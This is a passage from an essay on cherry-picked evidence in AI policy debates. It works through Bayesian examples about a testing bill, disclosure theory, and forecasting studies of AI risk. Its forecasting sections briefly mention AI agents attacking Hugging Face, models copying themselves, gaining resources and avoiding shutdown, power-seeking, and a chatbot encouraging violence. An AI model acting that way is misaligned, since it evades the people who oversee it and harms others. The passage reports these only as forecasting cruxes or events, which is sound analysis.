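The 27% figure assumes that the group would show one example however many it found, and a different rule would give a different answer. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, takes an example from Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* in which a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had planned to report those three flips whatever the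 results, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is only 6%.

If the trade group describes every long delay it found, and it describes only one, then the other four companies had none. The likelihood ratio is 3 × (½)⁴, or 3/16, and the legislator's estimate should fall to about 4.5%. The same true story can therefore justify a belief of 43%, 27% or 4.5%, depending on how the trade group chose it.

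In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that a listener's confidence should rise while a clever arguer is still adding points and drop sharply when he stops, because the listener learns only then that there are no more. The table applies this to a group that has asked five companies and describes every long delay it found, one after another.

| Long delays described so far | Estimate while the group may have more | Estimate once it has finished |
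|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 27% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 46% | 22% |
| 3 | 75% | 63% |
| 4 | 93% | 91% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% |

Even two genuine examples make the claim only slightly more likely. A witness with one minute to speak at a hearing might give one example no matter how many they had, so the legislator should ask whether there are others. If a witness has plenty of time and can offer only one, that weakens their case.

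### The mistake advocates make about their own evidence

The trade group's researcher, who made the calls, knows that one of the five companies had a long delay. On that evidence, the researcher should give the claim a probability of about 4.5%. But a researcher who has spent a month writing about the late company, and no longer thinks about the other four, will treat the example as though it had turned up by chance and give the claim a probability of 43%, almost ten times too high. A wary legislator who never saw the other four results but allowed for the search would be closer to the right answer.

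The competitive debaters in the self-persuasion study made a similar mistake when they judged a motion by the arguments they had gathered for their own side. The researcher is sincere, but the legislator shouldn't treat that sincerity as further evidence, because she would be counting the same late company twice.

Yudkowsky intended *The Bottom Line* mainly as a warning about this kind of self-deception. His example is a driver who doesn't want to pay for new brakes and collects reasons why the squealing might be harmless. The reasons may all be true, but the driver would have found some whatever state the brakes were in, so finding them is no evidence that the car is safe. An advocate can guard against this by recording every case they examine, including the ones they can't use, and checking that record before deciding what they believe.

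### Unknown searches and connected examples

A listener seldom knows how many places an advocate looked for evidence. In the example, one long delay supports an estimate of 43% if the group asked one company, 37% if it asked two, 27% if it asked five and 22% if it asked ten. If it asked twenty, the delay is almost no evidence, because the group was nearly certain to find one.

In the one-company case, the favourable answer keeps its full ratio of 3, even though the group would have kept quiet about an unfavourable one. Hiding bad results makes a good result less convincing only when the advocate had several chances to get a good one. So a single reassuring safety test published by a company is decent evidence if the company ran only that test, but very poor evidence if it ran twenty slightly different ones.

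Suppose the legislator thinks it equally likely that the group asked one company or twenty. Her estimate should be 25%, below the midpoint of the two answers (about 31%), because a group that asked twenty companies would almost always have an example to show her, while a group that asked one usually would not. Having an example therefore makes it 78% likely that the group asked twenty.

Selective evidence is less of a problem for claims that something can happen than for claims that it happens often. A safety campaigner who has combed through millions of chatbot conversations can find something alarming even if such conversations are rare. One real transcript of a model encouraging violence therefore proves that the model can do so, but is poor evidence that it often does.

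The calculations also assume that the five companies' experiences were independent. If they were correlated, a single chosen example would be stronger evidence than calculated, and a long list of examples would be weaker. Suppose all five companies used the same testing firm, so that either all of them were late or none was. Asking five companies would then be no different from asking one, and a single long delay would again support 43%. Five long delays would also support only 43%, compared with 98% if the experiences were independent.

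What people choose to report can be correlated too. Davis notes that listeners can allow for one person's selective reporting, because that account will differ from everyone else's, but they have more trouble when a whole community faces the same pressure. In his toy model, people get into trouble with their neighbours if they report more than one unwelcome fact for every three welcome ones. Every fact still gets out, since different people report different unwelcome facts, but the public hears the unwelcome ones a third as often. Davis made up the model's assumptions and tells readers to be sceptical of them. He proposes that people admit how they select what they report, because "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A trade group that wrote "we asked five companies and this was the longest delay" would let the legislator correct for the selection herself.

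### When rivals bring out the truth

Opponents may supply what an advocate leaves out, but one example from each side may add little. Suppose a campaign group that supports the bill has spoken to the same five companies. If each side shows the legislator one company that suits it, her estimate should be 25%, hardly different from the 27% she reached after hearing only the trade group, because with five companies to choose from, both sides would usually have something to show. If each side instead shows everything that helps it, she sees all five results and can reach the right answer. She also learns a lot if the campaigners wanted to object and had every chance to reply, but found no company without a long delay. Her estimate should then be 98%.

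*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes conditions under which an interested party will disclose everything. A salesman can hide facts about his product but can't lie about them, and the buyer can tell when he is hiding something. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is bad, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything, even if he has no rivals. The same reasoning applies if ten companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, which each can publish or keep secret. If all of them kept quiet, customers would assume an average score of 5.5, so the company with a 10 would publish. The average among the silent companies would then be 5, so the company with a 9 would publish too, and so on until customers took silence to mean a score of 1.

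Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A trade group with room for one example is in the salesman's position. But Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts exist. Milgrom mentions, but doesn't explore, the case in which nobody can verify the number. Outsiders often face this problem with AI companies because they don't know how many tests a company ran.

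In another possible outcome of Milgrom's model, the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom rejects this as unreasonable, because a buyer who is offered precise and true information does better by using it. Likewise, a voter who refuses to listen to anyone with a stake in AI would do better to use any precise and true information they offer.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between such parties brings out all the relevant facts. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the audience is well informed and understands everyone's motives, but that it is not generally enough if the audience is naive or poorly informed. Competition works much better when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, because the audience then needs less knowledge and shrewdness. In Gentzkow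 and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires that, whatever the truth is, somebody with the evidence wants it known.

The dispute over the invented bill could meet that condition, since the trade group wants people to know about long delays and the campaigners want people to know about short ones, but many real disputes don't. In a debate between a China hawk and a campaigner for a pause, neither would have a reason to bring up evidence that AGI is far off. Opponents also can't disclose evidence they don't have, so if only the companies know how long testing took, the campaigners can complain about missing data but can't supply it. And these models assume that the audience can verify what each party discloses, which is rarely possible when a company describes an AI model it hasn't released.

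Laboratory experiments suggest that real audiences are too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), some participants chose whether to disclose information to others. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann report that disclosure is generally incomplete in experiments of this kind, and that some people hide their news even when it is not the worst.

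The evidence on competition is more encouraging. Sheth (2021), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, found that competition led to more disclosure and left receivers better off. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, also found that rival sellers disclosed more, but buyers in their experiment didn't fully allow for selective reporting. These were simple games with clear rules and quick results. A legislator may wait years to learn whether an AI company misled her, so she gets little of the feedback that taught the participants to be wary.

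Hearing from more parties can even leave an audience worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosure costs money. A party that stays silent to save money expects to leave a bad impression, but it can also expect other parties' evidence to partly correct that impression. It therefore has less reason to pay for disclosure, and the audience may lose more from its silence than it gains from the others' evidence. The opposite can happen when hiding or falsifying information costs money, because each party's openness then encourages the others to be open. This is an argument for laws that penalise concealment, such as a duty to report every safety test.

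Yudkowsky writes in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that two clever arguers on opposite sides are almost as good as one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers. He is less optimistic about questions with many sides. In the debate over the testing bill, the best policy might be a shorter test or a test for only some models, but neither the bill's supporters nor its opponents have a reason to look for evidence about those options.

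### Four checks, in order

Few people will calculate likelihood ratios during a hearing, but four checks can provide much of the same benefit. They work best in the order below because each one depends on the results of the earlier ones.

**Evidence is easier to weigh when the claim is precise.** "Testing will cripple innovation" is too vague for anyone to say what evidence would count against it. "Testing typically delays a release by at least six months" is specific enough that a reader can estimate how often a long delay would occur if the claim were false. Precision also stops an advocate from proving a weak claim and presenting it as proof of a strong one. Nearly every company could provide an example of testing causing *some* delay, but none of those examples would be much reason to reject the bill. The race claim also became easier to assess once it was split into four claims.

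This check tends to favour whoever's concern is easiest to measure. A company can state how many weeks and dollars a test takes, but nobody can put such a firm number on the chance that the test prevents a disaster. A listener who insists on precision may ignore the larger consideration because it is harder to quantify. It is also easy to refute a precise version of the claim that its supporters never made.

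**Trace citations to the original data.** Suppose two newspapers, a think tank and a Senate witness all mention long delays. If each had independently found a different company, the combined likelihood ratio would be 3⁴, or 81, and the claim's probability would rise from 20% to 95%. If all four got the story from the same company, it should rise to 43% at most. When one blogger traced the citations on AI and biological weapons, they led back to a single classroom exercise. The trace should end at what the original researchers measured and what they compared it with.

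Tracing claims to their sources can't reveal results that nobody cited. The four companies with no long delay appear in no footnote, so a perfectly sourced report can still be badly one-sided. People who find a weak source also often overreact. If the evidence for a claim turns out to be worthless, the claim's probability should return to the 20% it started from, not drop to zero. It should fall below 20% if the advocate had searched hard for something better.

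**It helps to ask what the speaker would have said if the evidence had gone the other way.** The trade group would probably oppose the bill however long testing took, so its opposition alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Its example is still some evidence, and the legislator can find out how much by asking how many companies the group contacted and what happened at the others. If the group could answer but refuses, Milgrom's buyer would assume the worst and put the claim at 4.5%, though she should first rule out an innocent reason such as a confidentiality agreement. The most convincing answer is one the speaker gave in advance. If the group had named a company before that company's test began and promised to publish the result, a long delay would have justified putting the claim at the full 43%.

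Where there is no such promise, the speaker's record can help, especially if they have published unwelcome results before, kept a premise when it worked against them, or ever changed their conclusion because of the facts they cite. Many people fall somewhere between the salesman and the investigator. A reader of *The Bottom Line* gives the example of someone who tentatively writes down 65 when an unbiased estimate would be 45, looks at the evidence, and settles on 55. The evidence changed their answer, but it is still too high.

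This check goes wrong when someone has good reasons for holding a conclusion fixed. A physicist would be right to reject a perpetual-motion machine however well the demonstration went. The question is also hypothetical, so a listener who dislikes the speaker can always decide that the speaker would have said the same thing regardless. Even if that is so, the claim may still be true. Yudkowsky gives the example that when the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

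**A listener can look for statements made against the speaker's interest.** If the trade group volunteers that four of its five companies had no long delay, the legislator can believe it without seeing the records. The group would have little reason to say so if it were false, so the statement is much more likely to be made if it is true. Such admissions are especially useful when the facts are secret, because nobody else can disclose them. This step should come last because a listener can recognise an admission only after working out exactly what the claim is and what the speaker wants.

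A speaker's interest is easy to misjudge. A company that calls its own model dangerous seems to be admitting a problem, but it may also be advertising. Advocates also know that admissions make them look honest. *Strategic Argumentation*, a theoretical paper on biased experts, examines why such experts bring up facts that hurt their case when the audience doesn't know what they want. An expert can use a small concession to seem impartial to such an audience before making a much bigger claim. If the trade group admits that outside testers caught a few serious faults, the legislator has good evidence that they did but has learned nothing new about whether testing takes six months.

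## Ways to test advocates' beliefs against opponents and outcomes

Researchers have tried having people who disagree about AI answer their opponents, and have tried finding out years later who was right. A careful legislator can't do either with a trade group's staff, though she can ask the group what it left out.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study in which people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

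Eleven of the study's 22 participants were sceptics. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The other eleven were worried about AI, and many worked on AI safety. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had suggested some of them.

The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

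The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after the release of GPT-4. News seems to have influenced the concerned participants at least as much as their opponents did.

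The groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, so people whose estimates differ widely may still agree on policy.

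### Events that might change their minds

The researchers and participants collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", events that would change people's estimates of the risk if they happened, or didn't happen, by 2030. They turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how they would rate the risk if it happened.

The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If evaluators reached that conclusion, the concerned participant would raise their estimate to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely change theirs, so the gap would widen from about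 23 percentage points to 30. If evaluators didn't, the concerned participant would lower their estimate to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts give about a 22% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, so on average the answer would narrow the gap by only about one point.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though group loyalty could also explain the result.

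Most of the questions run until 2030, but events have already overtaken some of them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Apparently yes: the Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Roughly level with top human forecasters |
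| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | The federal order of June 2026 is voluntary |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguable |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Open until the end of 2030 |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most spectacular of these events, and the sceptics had thought such a proof twice as likely as the concerned group had. But neither group expected it to matter much to the risk. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it did not. People who now cite the proof to show that one side was right about extinction are relying on evidence that both groups had considered nearly irrelevant.

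It can be hard to settle whether the event in the fourth question has occurred. OpenAI's pause in training after its agents attacked Hugging Face might qualify, because the question lists autonomous hacking as power-seeking behaviour, but pausing training may not count as trying to disable a system. A concerned reader and a sceptical one could easily disagree about whether the event had occurred, and so about whether either should change their mind.

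People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. The concerned participants estimated the risk if AI caused two deadly accidents, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. They often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet the main reason they gave for lowering those estimates that spring was political attention to AI. Promises to update are still worth recording, because nobody could have noticed the inconsistency without them.

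### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts become more useful when someone scores them with a rule that rewards honesty, such as the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

Suppose a campaigner believes that a bill has a 70% chance of passing but is tempted to say 90%. Her expected score if she exaggerates is

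0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

If she gives her real view, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest of any answer. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if people always do best on average by reporting what they believe. The prizes in the self-persuasion study followed a version of this rule, but larger prizes did not reliably reduce the debaters' bias.

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.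 The paper suggests that people search for evidence confirming their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events. In support, it reports that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. This pattern fits that explanation, but people who sincerely think the danger is decades away would also forecast this way.

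By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

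Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, so these results don't clearly favour the experts, and so the more worried side. The experts had also been more hopeful than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but some of the experts' success on AI may have come from a general tendency to expect new technology to arrive quickly.

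The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the most accurate participants did not have distinctive views about the risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations between short-term accuracy and long-term risk estimates were close to zero.

### Following the same forecasters over time

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think tank researchers, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

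In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter measure than the better-known 50% horizon. The best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

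The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly matched the other two groups' forecasts. If the 80% horizon has since grown as fast as METR says the 50% horizon is growing, it passed eight hours in about October and will reach roughly 14 hours by the end of the year. This extrapolation is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but all three groups' forecasts were probably much too low.

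The survey asked panel members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' median forecast for AGI is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Nine months of visible progress seem to have changed superforecasters' views more than four months of argument did in 2022, though the questions and the groups were different.

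Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion about the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also expected it to be too slow. The heads of AI companies did comparatively well. Todd writes that it would have been about right to assume that anything they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. Although optimism helps them raise money, their predictions were more accurate than the cautious ones made by people with less financial interest in AI.

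Todd was judging a debate he had taken part in, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He admits his own numbers were too low, but this admission also suits him because it suggests he should have made his case more strongly.

### Stating the other side's case

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test to check whether people understand those they disagree with. Someone writes an argument as if they held the opposing view, and judges try to distinguish it from arguments by people who do hold it. The test does not measure fairness, since a skilled lobbyist could pass while planning to ignore everything the other side says.

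Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and concerned participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Against concern, both groups said that killing every human would be hard and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. For concern, both said that AI was improving quickly and might be difficult to align. But sceptics much more often listed, as a strong argument for concern, that society should be careful about terrible outcomes even when they are unlikely. Concerned participants needed that argument less because they thought catastrophe fairly likely.

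This was a looser test than Caplan's, because the researchers compared the lists themselves instead of asking judges to guess who had written what. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them. Still, ignorance of the arguments seems unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both groups could describe what their opponents thought and were still about 20 points apart after eight weeks.

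An advocate can also know an opponent's arguments but misjudge how convincing other people find them. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk in the 2022 tournament overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. An advocate who makes this mistake may think that critics privately agree but deny it for convenience. Asking advocates to predict their opponents' median estimate would expose the error, and a prediction is much easier to score than an essay.

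### Keeping forecasters apart from advocates

An organisation can also protect its forecasts from its own campaigns by recording them before it chooses a position and by disclosing what its staff and funders stand to gain. It can keep its forecasters out of the team that argues for policies, so that nobody's promotion depends on producing numbers that support those policies. The US Air Force had no such separation during the missile gap.

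The Forecasting Research Institute is a partial example of separation. Its job is to collect and score forecasts, and it names Open Philanthropy as the funder of its adversarial collaboration. But Open Philanthropy's staff also suggested concerned participants and recommended reading for the sceptics. Its researchers were to judge whether AI deserved the credit for solving a famous mathematical problem and whether AI had caused a catastrophe. On the catastrophe question, half the judges were to come from staff who work on global health and half from staff who work on long-term risks. This reduces the danger of bias, but all the judges would still work for the funder.

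Rosenberg and colleagues specified that if the answer to a question about American regulation was unclear, a panel of forecasters would decide, with each camp recommending half of them. This was a better arrangement than letting the concerned side choose all the experts, as it would for the question of whether anyone had solved the alignment problem in theory.

AI companies have adopted parts of this approach. For example, Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers and its arrangement with METR separate the assessor from the company but don't give the assessor full control over the result.

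Individuals can easily disclose their stakes. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that AI forecasting systems have come close to the best humans, and discloses that he works with a company that makes one. Good Judgment has the opposite stake, which is just as relevant, because it sells human forecasts. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it complained that the institute that runs ForecastBench had made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI forecasting than they were. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the benchmark. The announcement doesn't refute the complaint, which was about how the institute had summarised a survey.

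AI forecasters could make an outside opinion cheaper to get before taking a position. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas AI systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports results slightly less favorable to AI. Ten professionals narrowly beat a team of the ten best AI systems, by a margin well within chance, and four of the professionals beat every individual system.

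A campaign group could ask several AI systems how long outside testing would delay new models, and publish the answers before deciding whether to support a testing law. But policy questions usually ask what will happen *if* a law passes, and Alexander lists such conditional forecasting as something researchers have yet to test in these systems. AI companies also build the models, so the models' forecasts about regulating those companies would need checking for bias, just as people's forecasts do.

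### What scores can't settle

Showing that one forecaster is better than another takes many questions. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. A comparison of their Brier scores would need about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the first was better. The 2022 tournament has resolved 38 questions in three years. Extinction will provide at most one answer, and if it happens, nobody will be alive to collect on a bet that it would.

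Advocates can also choose which questions they forecast. A company that expects good news about disease and bad news about jobs can publish forecasts only about disease, build an excellent record, and cite it in a hearing on jobs. This is another case of filtered evidence, and proper scoring doesn't prevent it because every published forecast may be honest. Letting opponents write half the questions would help.

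Even neutral researchers find it hard to write a question that captures what people disagree about. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both camps cared whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals. But a question about whether scientists would publish at least four demonstrations of this moved neither camp's median, and one participant explained that such a demonstration would not be very hard to produce. Published results also depend on what companies choose to announce. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Many respondents had thought companies would be reluctant to announce high scores on such a test, so their forecasts were partly about what companies would publish.

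Some critics object to using a single probability. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. Its example is a die that has one face with a star, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. An advocate who says "one in six" and an opponent who says "four in six" may know the same things about the die. Giving a range would make this clear, but an advocate can give a range so wide that no outcome could prove them wrong.

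Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration will have answers by the end of 2030. The institute could then ask the same 22 people for new estimates and compare any changes with those they predicted in 2023. If a sceptic said that a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, but then found a reason to ignore it when it came, that would show the kind of bias that eight weeks of discussion could not reveal.
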